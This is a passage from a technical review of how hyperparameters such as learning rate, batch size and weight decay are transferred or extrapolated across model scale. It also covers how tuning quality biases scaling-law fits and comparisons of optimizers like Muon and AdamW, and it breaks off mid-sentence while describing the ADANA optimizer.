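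Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) derived α = 1/2 in *Tensor Programs VI* for networks whose blocks each contain one layer of weights. Independent random contributions from L blocks add up to about √L, so dividing by √L keeps the total steady. With Adam, the learning rate also has to fall as 1/√L. In their image classifiers, the best value of the learning-rate constant left after depth scaling stabilized at a depth of 64 and stayed about the same up to 1,024.

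The same theory implies that no rule of this kind can reliably transfer settings for transformer blocks, because they contain more than one layer of weights. Yang and colleagues tested transformers trained on about 4 billion tokens each. At the end of training, the best learning rate fell with depth L roughly as 1/√L, but halfway through training it hardly changed with depth. They concluded that the rule might be useful but was "likely to be brittle", even to a change in training time.

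In *Don't be lazy*, a later paper from Cerebras, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion with α = 1, which they call CompleteP. It divides each block's output by L and leaves the hidden layers' learning rate unchanged with depth. They trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and initial weights stayed stable as depth changed with CompleteP, but not with standard parametrization, μP or α = 1/2. With 20 tokens per parameter, the choice of learning rate mattered much less, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed 11.8 percent less compute than μP to reach the same loss when each used its best shape, and 34.4 percent less with 179 layers.

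This affects what scaling studies conclude about the shape of a model. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best width was about 100 times the number of layers, and many developers adopted that ratio. With CompleteP, a ratio of 10 was still close to optimal. Dey and colleagues argue that earlier studies gave deep models unsuitable settings, which put them at a disadvantage against shallower models of the same size. They make the same criticism of *Gemstones*, which had favored shallower models.

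*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for α. In its experiments, the best learning rate transferred across depth with both α = 1/2 and α = 1, and α = 1/2 did slightly better on the largest model. It also reports that the code released with CompleteP did not follow the CompleteP paper's rule for AdamW's tiny stabilizing constant. That may explain why α = 1/2 failed in the earlier experiments, although the two teams' models also differed in other ways.

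### Weight decay

*Tensor Programs V* listed weight decay among the settings that μP does not transfer. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) that weight decay largely determines whether the learning rate transfers.

In the usual version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth caused by the updates. From then on, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ). If a model is made four times wider, μP divides η by four, so the relative updates end up half as large if λ stays the same. Multiplying λ by four keeps them the same size.

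The smaller updates should be correct under μP, which assumes that an update has a larger relative effect in a wider layer. Kosson and colleagues measured this effect in language models and found that it stops depending on width soon after training starts. For the rest of the run, the relative updates should be the same size at every width, and learning rates transferred well only when λ rose to compensate. They argue that μP's lower learning rate acts mainly as extra warmup, and they could largely replace it with a longer explicit warmup.

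CompleteP also raises weight decay in proportion to width, whereas all the Cerebras-GPT models used 0.1. If Kosson and colleagues are right, the wider μP models' updates may have been too small late in training.

### Training length and batch size

*Tensor Programs V* reported that settings also transfer across training time, based on small models trained for at least 5,000 updates, but later experiments found that the best settings drift steadily with longer training. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compared models with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, trained under μP on up to 100 billion tokens. Their best learning rates agreed at every training length but fell slightly with longer training.

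Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of updates when the batch size stays fixed. Their rule for batch size is to double both the learning rate and the weight decay when each batch has four times as many tokens. If the number of training tokens and the batch size grow by the same factor, the two corrections cancel. They fitted scaling laws with and without the correction for training length, and the law for the corrected models leveled off at a lower loss. This is encouraging, but estimates of that level, the irreducible loss, are often unstable.

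*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube root instead of a square root. For a run with 100 times more updates, the square root lowers the learning rate tenfold and the cube root lowers it 4.6-fold. The two rules therefore differ by about a factor of two. Filatov and colleagues saw a shift of about that size from changing the random seed, so it would take many runs to tell which rule is right.

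Cerebras-GPT shows how this could affect a ladder. The 40M model used for tuning ran for about 4,600 updates, and the 2.7B model ran for about 49,000. The square-root rule would have lowered the base learning rate from 0.006 to about 0.0043 for the 111M model and 0.0018 for the 2.7B model, but it stayed at 0.006. A mismatch that grows with model size makes the loss exponent too low. The μP series' advantage over the fitted curve did shrink from 0.6 percent at 590M to 0.2 percent at 2.7B, though seed noise alone could produce that change.

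The theory is also unfinished. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls growing training length a major challenge.

### More settings, more tuning at small sizes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, weight decay and other settings separately for each part of a 50-million-parameter model. The best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they transferred the separate settings to a model trained with about 420 times more compute, the advantage fell to roughly 1.3 times.

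This bears on the claim that small models gain most from tuning. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.15) with shared settings, gains of this size would lower the exponent to about 0.136. So even a series of models with well-tuned shared settings may give a somewhat steeper law than one with finer tuning. But the large model used settings found on the small one, and tuning it directly might have helped it more. The team doesn't know whether the advantage shrank because the settings transferred imperfectly or because larger models have less to gain.

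### When tuning every size is unaffordable

Despite these limits, μP can make a study possible that would otherwise take too much compute. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to approximate slow calculations of how likely specific particle collisions are. Only the learning rate and regularization (measures against overfitting) strongly affected performance. Tuning both across all their model sizes, dataset sizes and training lengths would still have taken more compute than they had, so they adopted μP.

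μP worked for their simple network. In short tests, the best starting learning rate was about 0.001 at every size. For the main study they used 0.00027, the best rate for a small network with their longest training. They acknowledge that this rate was too low for shorter runs but found that it had little effect on performance. Regularization still needed tuning under μP, and they say that tuning it could have improved their results on small datasets.

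Bahl and colleagues' transformer had losses that followed a power law less closely than their simple network's, and its learning rates became unstable when transferred to larger versions. They blame poor hyperparameters, which would support the idea that tuning makes scaling laws smooth. But several further hyperparameter searches brought only marginal improvements, so the architecture itself may have been responsible.

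Instead of transferring the learning rate from a small model, researchers can measure how the best value changes across small runs and extrapolate, as Yang and colleagues recommended for deep transformers. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches on models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Extrapolating with a fitted formula gave better benchmark scores at both sizes than transfer with μP, even though the version of μP they tested included corrections for depth, weight decay and training length.

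## Formulas that predict the best hyperparameters for larger models

Researchers can extrapolate the best settings from sweeps on small models, much as they extrapolate the loss. For example, if the best learning rate is 0.008 at 10 million parameters and 0.004 at 100 million, a straight line through these points on logarithmic axes has a slope of −0.30 and gives 0.002 at a billion. Unlike μP, this method needs no changes to the model, and it can also cover batch size and training length.

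### Three formulas

DeepSeek's researchers made both settings depend only on compute C. Porian and colleagues made them depend only on model size N, because every model in their sweep trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, proposed Step Law, in which the learning rate depends on both N and the number of training tokens D, and the batch size depends on D alone. With η for the learning rate and B for the batch size in tokens, the formulas are:

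- DeepSeek: η = 0.3188·C^(−0.125) and B = 0.292·C^0.3271
- Porian: η = 3.7·N^(−0.36) and B = 0.7576·N^0.703
- Step Law: η = 1.79·N^(−0.713)·D^0.307 and B = 0.58·D^0.571

The constants for DeepSeek are those that Li and colleagues give in their comparison of published formulas.

Step Law comes from by far the largest search of the three. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models, which took nearly a million GPU hours. They used a grid of eight learning rates and eight batch sizes. Their models ranged from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. They left the largest combination, 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, out of the fit to test the formula.

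### The formulas applied to one model

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2×10^20 operations. For this model the formulas give:

| Formula | Learning rate | Batch size (tokens) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.0010 | 1.08 million | 18,500 |
| Porian | 0.0021 | 1.61 million | 12,400 |
| Step Law | 0.0010 | 0.44 million | 45,300 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of two and the batch sizes by a factor of almost four. A newer formula, fitted by Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, widens the range of learning rates. It gives a batch size of about 0.45 million tokens, which agrees with Step Law's, and a learning rate of 0.0005, which is half of Step Law's.

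A grid of runs by Porian and colleagues shows roughly how much these differences affect the loss. They trained their 901M model on 14 billion tokens with 13 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The settings from their own formula, a learning rate of 0.0024 and a batch size of 1.31 million tokens, gave the lowest loss, 2.943 nats. For the same run, DeepSeek's formula gives a learning rate of 0.0010 and a batch size of 0.93 million tokens. The nearest runs in the grid used a learning rate of 0.0012 and reached 2.947 nats with a batch size of 1.31 million tokens and 2.970 with 0.66 million, so DeepSeek's settings would probably raise the loss by between 0.01 and 0.02 nats.

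The increase in loss from Step Law's settings (a learning rate of 0.00096 and a batch size of 0.36 million tokens) is harder to estimate. The only run with a similar batch size used a learning rate 2.5 times higher and reached a loss of 3.050. A lower rate would probably have worked better at that batch size, but even the runs with twice the batch size were at least 0.027 nats above the best run. Step Law's settings therefore probably raise the loss by between 0.03 and 0.11 nats. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss by 0.02 nats at this scale takes about 14 percent more compute, and lowering it by 0.11 nats takes about twice the compute.

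Li and colleagues got a different ranking in their own test. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, they compared each formula's settings with the best of 120 combinations. The loss was 0.09 percent higher than the best with Step Law's settings, 0.37 percent higher with Porian's and 0.93 percent higher with DeepSeek's. The best loss was a little over 2 nats, so these gaps are about 0.002, 0.008 and 0.02 nats.

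Each formula did best in the setup that produced it, probably because the best settings depend on the rest of the training recipe. Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, while Li and colleagues lowered it to 0.00001 by the end of every run. Ajroldi and colleagues found that runs with small batches and high learning rates gain the most from learning rate decay, so the best batch size should be smaller when the recipe includes it. Li and colleagues also found that the best peak rate is lower when the schedule ends at a tenth of the peak instead of at a small fixed value. Porian and colleagues suggest that weight decay may explain why their learning rates are two to three times higher than DeepSeek's.

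### Longer training and the learning rate

The formulas also disagree about whether longer training calls for a higher or lower learning rate. Step Law doubles the rate when the number of training tokens, D, increases tenfold. But *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) found that longer runs need lower rates, and *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* found that the best rate falls as D^(−0.32), so the same increase roughly halves it.

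Batch size explains most of this contradiction. Ajroldi and colleagues analyzed the same runs in two ways. When they chose the best batch size and learning rate together, the best learning rate rose by 22 percent with ten times more tokens. When they held the batch size fixed, the best learning rate fell with longer training. Longer runs favor larger batches, which allow higher learning rates, and this can more than offset the reduction from longer training. A learning-rate formula therefore works only with its own batch-size rule. If hardware fixes the batch size, Step Law's formula will raise the learning rate for longer runs when it should be lowered.

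Extrapolated learning rates can be fairly accurate when the recipe stays the same. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* used runs of up to 100 billion tokens to predict the best rate for longer ones, with errors of 10 to 15 percent. Keeping the rate unchanged gave an error of over 250 percent. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 983 million parameters and tested it on a 1.7B model. The predicted learning rates were off by 37 percent on average and the batch sizes by 22 percent. When they estimated the true optimum from a smooth surface fitted to the 1.7B runs, the errors fell to 28 and 10 percent. These prediction errors are smaller than the twofold shifts that Filatov and colleagues saw from changing the random seed.

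The best learning rate may also deviate from a power law at larger scales. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens, with a fixed batch size. The best learning rates for large models and long runs were higher than a power law fitted to smaller runs predicted. They then predicted the best rate for the 707M model at 100 billion tokens from shorter runs of the same model, which together used 13 percent of the full run's compute. The predicted rate was too low, and training with it gave a loss 0.0066 nats higher than training with the best rate. They estimated that closing this small gap would take 17 percent more compute, because a model this far into training improves slowly.

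Yang and colleagues got much better predictions from the effective learning rate, which measures how far each update turns the weights instead of how far it moves them. With the same runs, the gap fell to 0.0005 nats and the extra compute to 1.2 percent. The turning depends on the size of the weights as well as the ordinary learning rate, because the same step turns large weights less than small ones. When the learning rate is low, the size of the weights takes a long time to settle, and Yang and colleagues argue that a somewhat higher rate helps by shortening that period. If they are right, a plain power law predicts learning rates that are too low for the largest models, which would make the loss exponent too low as well.

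### Other settings that affect the fit

A formula that predicts two hyperparameters depends on the values of the others. When Porian and colleagues kept β2 at 0.95, which works poorly with small batches, the best batch size stopped shrinking for the smallest models, so it didn't follow a clear power law. When they also tried β2 values of 0.99 and 0.999, the best batch size followed a clear trend across all model sizes.

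Warmup could have a similar effect on Step Law. Li and colleagues used a warmup of 2,000 updates in every run. With 2 billion training tokens and the largest batch in their grid, a run would have only 477 updates and end before warmup did. Even with a batch of 524,288 tokens, warmup would take up about half of the run. This puts large batches at a disadvantage in short runs, which could make the best batch size appear to grow faster with D than it really does. Ajroldi and colleagues used the same warmup but left out combinations in which it took up more than 30 percent of the run. They found that the best batch size grew with the number of tokens to the power 0.46, compared with 0.571 in Step Law, although other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

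### The choice of validation data

The best settings also depend on which text the researcher uses to measure the loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from the Russian company Yandex that has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. To predict the best settings, the team fitted a law to models with about 5 and 10 billion parameters, trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens. The fitted law depended strongly on both the validation data and the functional form, though the report gives figures only for the data. With validation text held out from the training data, the law predicted a learning rate of 0.00051 for the full model. With other validation sets, the average prediction was 0.00082, with a standard deviation of 0.00021.

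The team changed its validation data after testing the predicted settings directly. In runs of 2 trillion tokens, it compared them against training with half the predicted batch size and a correspondingly lower learning rate. Training with the smaller batch gave significantly better scores on ten benchmarks, a significantly worse score on one, and no significant difference on the other 48. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences among 59 benchmarks, so the predicted settings were probably not the best for benchmark performance.

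The team then checked how well rankings of models by different validation losses matched their rankings by benchmark score. Agreement was 42 percent for held-out training text and between 87 and 94 percent for selected sets of web pages, code and benchmark data. The higher figures are probably too optimistic, because the team chose some of the sets for their agreement with benchmarks and measured one of the losses on benchmark data. Still, the best settings for predicting ordinary text may not be best for the tasks developers care about.

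In a preliminary run at the predicted learning rate, the loss then jumped suddenly, an instability the team had not seen in smaller models. They fixed this by adding a penalty on large values inside the network rather than lowering the learning rate. The formula had been fitted to models that trained successfully, so the team couldn't have used it to predict a new kind of failure at the larger size.

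The benefit from the predicted settings was also modest. In a series of 2-trillion-token runs, new training data raised the average benchmark score by 3.9 points, a new architecture added 1.7, and the new hyperparameters added 0.5. With the new hyperparameters, the mathematics average rose by 3.3 points, but the programming average fell by 1.3.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) checked a similar formula against Kimi K2, a model from another developer. The formula gave a learning rate of 0.00035, while Kimi K2's developers had used 0.0002. The report treats this comparison as only suggestive because the two models' recipes differed in many ways. Also, nobody outside Kimi K2's team knows whether 0.0002 was the best rate for that model.

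### A formula for continued pretraining

Developers often train an existing model further on new data, which complicates the use of these formulas because the model doesn't start from scratch. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, convert the earlier training into an equivalent amount of compute. They first fit the loss of small models on the new data as L₀ + αC^(−γ). If the existing model starts with a loss of L_init on that data, its equivalent compute is

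C_pre = (α/(L_init − L₀))^(1/γ).

C_pre is the compute needed to match the already trained model's loss by training from scratch on the new data. Adding the compute planned for the new run gives the total used in the formulas for learning rate and batch size. For a model with 8 billion parameters, C_pre was 7×10^20 operations, about 1/400 of the compute used in its original training, and the total was about 2.8×10^21.

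The evidence behind the formulas is thin. For each of two architectures, Zhou and colleagues trained models of only two sizes, 100 and 500 million parameters, with three learning rates and three batch sizes. The fit has more than two points because they used losses from many points in each run, but with only two sizes, they couldn't tell whether the trend bends as models grow. The predictions also fall outside the range they tested. The largest batch size they tested was 256, but they predicted 768 for the 8B model and 1,600 for a second model. The predicted learning rate for the 8B model, 0.00005, was half the lowest rate tested.

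The results for the 8B model show mainly that a wide range of settings works:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 (predicted) | 768 (predicted) | 51.3 |
| 0.00003 | 768 | 51.0 |
| 0.0005 | 768 | 47.6 |
| 0.00005 | 256 | 51.0 |
| 0.00005 | 1,600 | 51.1 |

Only the learning rate ten times higher than predicted did clearly worse. The other differences are at most 0.3 points, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs. Using the full compute of the original training instead of C_pre gave a learning rate 2.5 times lower and a batch size of 1,280, and the model still scored 51.1. The test supports using the formula to avoid very bad settings, but it doesn't show that the formula finds the optimum.

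### Cheaper searches

Grid searches use many runs on settings that earlier results have already shown to be poor. *Tune As You Scale* (Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues, 2023) introduced CARBS, a method that uses the results so far to choose new runs and increases model size as it goes. It keeps track of the runs that no other run has beaten on both performance and training time, then proposes small changes to their settings, including model size and number of tokens. It predicts each candidate's performance and training time with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. CARBS favors the candidates with the largest expected improvement over the best known performance for their training time.

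As CARBS moves its search toward longer and larger runs, the best settings it finds along the way form a scaling law for each hyperparameter. It regularly repeats the best configurations, because a run that did well by luck could skew the search. Fetterman and colleagues designed CARBS partly so that every point in a scaling study would be well tuned. In a 2022 survey they cite, fewer than a third of researchers used more than 25 tuning trials.

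According to Imbue's *Scaling Laws For Every Hyperparameter Via Cost-Aware HPO*, CARBS tuned 19 settings at once and reproduced the Chinchilla law with 340 runs, using models of 19 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Imbue concludes that this took less compute than the original study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used more runs and models up to ten times larger. Porian and colleagues used 642 runs to tune three settings, but they wanted a dense map of the results, not only the best ones. The CARBS result shows that a search over many settings can recover the law, but Imbue had no untuned series for comparison, and Hoffmann and colleagues had found the same law without such a search.

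Power-Law Entropy Search, the adaptive method from Chen and colleagues, aims directly at the formula for the best setting:

log θ* = log c + α·log N + β·log D,

where θ* is the best value of a hyperparameter. A Gaussian process fitted to the runs so far generates many plausible loss surfaces. The lowest point of each surface at each size gives an estimate of θ*, and the spread of these estimates shows how uncertain it is. A regression then gives the three constants and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes their joint uncertainty. The method scores a possible run by

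(log det Σ_before − log det Σ_after)/(N·D)^d.

The numerator is the expected reduction in uncertainty, and the denominator penalizes runs that need more compute. A larger d favors smaller runs. Most of the chosen runs used less than 2 percent of the compute of one run at the target size.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on an artificial loss function, a statistical model of Li and colleagues' results, and real training runs. The saving over grid search was more than tenfold in all three tests. In the second test, the search targeted only the learning-rate formula but also recovered the batch-size formula, probably because runs near the best learning rate were informative about both.

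The method's confidence estimates are reliable only if the best settings follow a power law. The artificial test was built so that they follow one exactly, so it couldn't show what happens if the trend bends away from a power law. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a bend would bias the extrapolation. It could also make the search stop too early, because the stopping rule accounts for uncertainty about the power law's constants but not about whether a power law is the right formula.

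### Judging one fitted law with another

When a formula sets the hyperparameters of the models used to fit a loss law, any errors in the formula carry over to the law. If the formula's learning rates get further from optimal as models grow, the fitted loss exponent will be too low. A larger test model that uses the same formula can still fall on the fitted curve, so this test can miss the error.

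The allocation exponent depends on how a formula treats models that use the same compute. The table shows what happens to the settings when a model has four times as many parameters and a quarter as many tokens:

| Formula | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Porian | 1.6 times lower | 2.7 times larger |
| Step Law | 4.1 times lower | 2.2 times smaller |

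DeepSeek's formula gives every model on an IsoFLOP curve the same settings, while Porian's and Step Law's formulas change the batch size in opposite directions as model size increases. Unless the best settings differ greatly between training recipes, at least two of the three formulas must tune some models on the curve worse than others.

Porian and colleagues' formula could also favor Hoffmann's law, because it comes from runs at that law's recommended ratio. A simple calculation shows how large this bias might be. Near the bottom of an IsoFLOP curve, the loss rises roughly as k·(x − x₀)², where x is the logarithm of model size and x₀ marks the true optimum. Suppose the tuning gap also rises, as g·(x − x₂₀)², away from the size x₂₀ that gets 20 tokens per parameter. The lowest measured loss is then at

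x = (k·x₀ + g·x₂₀)/(k + g),

which lies between the two. The size that gets 20 tokens per parameter grows as C^0.5, so the measured allocation exponent is pulled toward 0.5. If the true exponent were 0.60 and g were a quarter of k, the measured one would be 0.58. To turn 0.60 into 0.51, g would have to be nine times as large as k, meaning that the tuning gap would have to rise far more steeply than the loss curve itself.

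Porian and colleagues' estimates suggest a much smaller effect. For models with more than 15 million parameters trained on more than 10 tokens per parameter, their settings gave a loss within about 0.01 nats of the best. The gaps were larger for smaller models and shorter runs. When they left out the two smallest compute budgets, correcting for the remaining gaps changed the allocation exponent only from 0.489 to 0.50.

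The most direct protection against circularity is to try other settings at the largest size, as Porian and colleagues did with their 901M model and Ajroldi and colleagues did at 1.7B. This takes several large runs, but it tests the predicted settings without relying on either fitted law. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead adds batch size to the loss law by splitting the training tokens into the number of updates and the number of tokens per update. The fit can then include runs with poor batch sizes, so it doesn't need a separate formula to avoid them, and it correctly recovered how the best batch size grows. However, the law has no term for the learning rate, which still has to come from a sweep or another formula.

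## Comparing optimizers and architectures by their scaling curves

Formulas for hyperparameters help a developer who has already settled on a training method. Researchers also use scaling curves to choose the method. They train small models with an established method and a new one, measure how far ahead the new one is, and check whether its lead lasts as the models grow. Every measured loss includes a tuning gap, so

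measured lead = tuned lead + (established method's gap − new method's gap).

If imperfect tuning raises the loss of both methods by the same amount, the measured difference between them is still correct. But people tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, or they run both with the same settings, which may suit one better. If the losses rise by different amounts, the measured lead of one method over the other is wrong, and if that error changes with model size, so is the trend in the lead.

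### Speedups over AdamW

AdamW scales the update of each parameter separately. Several newer optimizers, including Muon, SOAP and Kron, treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon takes the running average of a matrix's gradients and adjusts it to act about equally strongly in every direction, so that a few directions don't dominate the update. Many papers claim that new optimizers reach a given loss 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW.

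In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) suspected that papers proposing new optimizers had compared them with weak AdamW baselines. Several of these papers used AdamW settings copied from GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of these papers claimed for their new optimizers.

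The team then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the 20 tokens per parameter from Hoffmann's law. They first tuned every hyperparameter of every optimizer by coordinate descent. Starting from roughly the published settings, they tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter while keeping the others fixed, and adopted a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change helped. For AdamW at 130M, a longer warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

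They did this for six combinations of model size and data. Doing it everywhere would have taken too much compute, so they next looked for hyperparameters that they could leave alone. A setting qualified if a single value came within 0.0064 nats of the best loss in all six combinations. AdamW had four settings that didn't qualify: learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size. Muon had only the learning rate. The team retuned these sensitive settings in six more combinations of up to 520M parameters. For the 1.2B models, they extrapolated each sensitive setting h with the formula

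h = c·N^(−a)·D^(−b) + d,

where a, b, c and d are fitted constants.

Similar optimizers needed quite different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, so comparing all three at 0.1 would handicap Kron and Lion.

Wen and colleagues measured each optimizer's speedup over AdamW, meaning how many times as many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. With every optimizer tuned, no speedup exceeded 1.4 on models of up to 520M parameters. The matrix-based optimizers averaged about 1.3, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 at 1.2B parameters. At that size, Muon averaged 66.98 on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

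Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how precise the tuning had to be. For a 1.2B model, a speedup of 1.1 lowers the loss by about 0.013 nats with 24 billion training tokens and 0.007 with 193 billion. An error of 0.003 nats, the threshold for adopting a new value, would change the speedup by 0.02 to 0.04. That is too little to explain the fall from 1.3 to 1.1, but an error of 0.0064 nats could account for much of the remaining speedup. The extrapolated settings are also less certain for Muon than for AdamW. The team checked AdamW's with a full search at 1.2B and found them within 0.003 nats of the best, but reports no such check for Muon. Coordinate descent can also miss improvements that require changing two settings together, such as batch size and learning rate.

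Other careful comparisons reach different conclusions. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that the gains persist at larger scales. Its scaling experiments used batches of about 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues' tuned batches were never smaller than 400,000. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* ranked two AdamW variants, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this ranking mostly to the benchmark's batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, because AdEMAMix and Mars average out gradient noise, which is worst in small batches. The benchmark's larger runs also used learning rates two to eight times lower than those Wen and colleagues found best. A ranking of optimizers may therefore hold only near the batch size used to produce it.

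### An untuned lead that shrinks while the tuned one grows

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured a new method's lead over its baseline at three model sizes, with and without tuning. The method, called scaled weight decay, is a small change to Muon. Ordinarily, each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay. Scaled weight decay also multiplies this fraction by the current learning rate divided by its peak, so the decay weakens faster as the learning rate falls. With the same λ and a cosine schedule, it applies 73 percent as much decay over the whole run. Comparing the two methods at the same λ therefore changes the total amount of decay as well as its schedule.

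The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They had 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. The default settings came from a formula that Microsoft had fitted for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

With the default settings, scaled decay led by 0.0350 bits per byte at the smallest size, equivalent to using 1.52 times the compute. Xin then tried three learning rates with a range of values for ηλ, fitted a quadratic surface to each method's losses, and retrained both methods at their fitted optima with four random seeds. The lead fell to 0.0026 bits per byte (95 percent interval 0.0018 to 0.0034), equivalent to 1.03 times the compute, so about 93 percent of the original lead had come from tuning. Scaled decay led with all four seeds, but the interval extends below 0.002, the threshold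 Xin had set in advance for practical importance.

At the two larger sizes, Xin varied only ηλ. The table uses this simpler search at all three sizes, which gives a slightly larger lead after tuning at the smallest size than the fuller search does. The last two columns give the best ηλ as a multiple of the default.

| Active parameters | Lead with default settings | Lead after tuning | Best ηλ, constant decay | Best ηλ, scaled decay |
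|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9M | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 3.9M | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 15M | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

After tuning, scaled decay's lead grows by 43 percent from the smallest size to the largest, but with the default settings it shrinks by 31 percent. A researcher who saw only the default runs would reasonably expect scaled decay to be useless for large models.

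Xin's explanation is that the default ηλ was too high for both methods, especially for constant decay, but suited larger models better. The paper's figures allow a rough check. With the earlier approximation of the tuning gap as s·d², the fits at 15M give a sensitivity s of about 0.0086 bits per byte for constant decay and 0.0059 for scaled decay. If s had these values at every size, the shift in the best settings would shrink the difference between the two tuning gaps from 0.027 to 0.019 bits per byte. The measured difference shrank from 0.031 to 0.019, so the shift would explain about two thirds of the drop. The rest may be because the smaller models were more sensitive to weight decay.

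The growth of the tuned lead is less certain than the shrinking of the untuned lead. The tuned lead grew by 0.0015 bits per byte, about twice as much as the lead varied between seeds at the smallest size (0.0007), and Xin used one seed per setting at the two larger sizes. The fitted optimum also fell outside the range of values tried for scaled decay at 3.9M and for both methods at 15M. In those cases, Xin used the lower of the fitted loss and the best observed loss. A wider sweep could change the tuned lead enough to affect this result.

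Extrapolating the best settings didn't solve the problem either. A law fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted multiples of 0.44 and 0.95 at 15M, but the fitted optima were 0.33 and 0.63. Using the predicted values would have raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte with constant decay and 0.0020 with scaled decay. These errors are large relative to scaled decay's lead of 0.0051, but they partly cancel, so the measured lead would have been 0.0045.

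If the best setting depends on the total amount of decay, the best ηλ for scaled decay should be 1.36 times that for constant decay under the cosine schedule, and Xin measured 1.41 at the smallest size. With a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, the ratio should have been about 1.05, but it was 0.29, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

These results don't contradict Wen and colleagues, who compared Muon with AdamW and tuned both. But they show that an optimizer's lead can shrink because the difference in tuning quality shrinks. AdamW has more settings that need retuning as models grow than Muon does, so if the search left AdamW slightly worse tuned at 130M than at 520M, that could explain part of the decline in Muon's speedup.

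### Whether optimizers change the exponent

A better optimizer could shift the scaling curve without changing its slope, or it could raise the loss exponent, in which case its advantage keeps growing with compute. Even very small differences in the exponent matter. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.150) with one optimizer and C^(−0.155) with another, and the two are equal at some small budget. When the second optimizer uses 1,000 times that budget, the first needs 26 percent more compute to reach the same loss. The tuning errors in the earlier invented ladder changed the exponent by about eight times the difference between these two optimizers.

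Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, report a far larger difference. They used random-feature regression, a simplified model of a neural network in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the N weights of the last layer. The inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In the setting they consider closest to natural language, plain gradient descent gave a scaling exponent of 0.12. The natural gradient, which corrects for the uneven variation, gave 0.31, as did a stand-in for Muon. A stand-in for AdamW gave 0.16.

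However, the experiment compares unfinished training with finished training. Gradient descent got 2,000 steps at every model size, while the natural-gradient result came from solving for the best weights directly. At N = 5,000, gradient descent was still about 86 percent above the best possible loss. If it was close to the best loss at N = 200, the smallest size in the fit, this shortfall alone would lower its exponent by

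ln 1.86/ln(5,000/200) = 0.19,

which is almost the whole measured difference. A better learning rate would hardly have helped, because the one they used was already three quarters of the highest stable value. Gradient descent needed more steps, especially for the larger models. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that their exponents describe training with a fixed budget. Language-model ladders usually give larger models longer runs, so the difference may not carry over.

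Experiments with real language models point to a smaller effect. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* introduces ADANA, a version of AdamW whose running averages reach back over a growing part of the run instead of a fixed number of updates. At step t it uses

β1 = β2 = 1 − δ/(δ + t), with δ usually 8,

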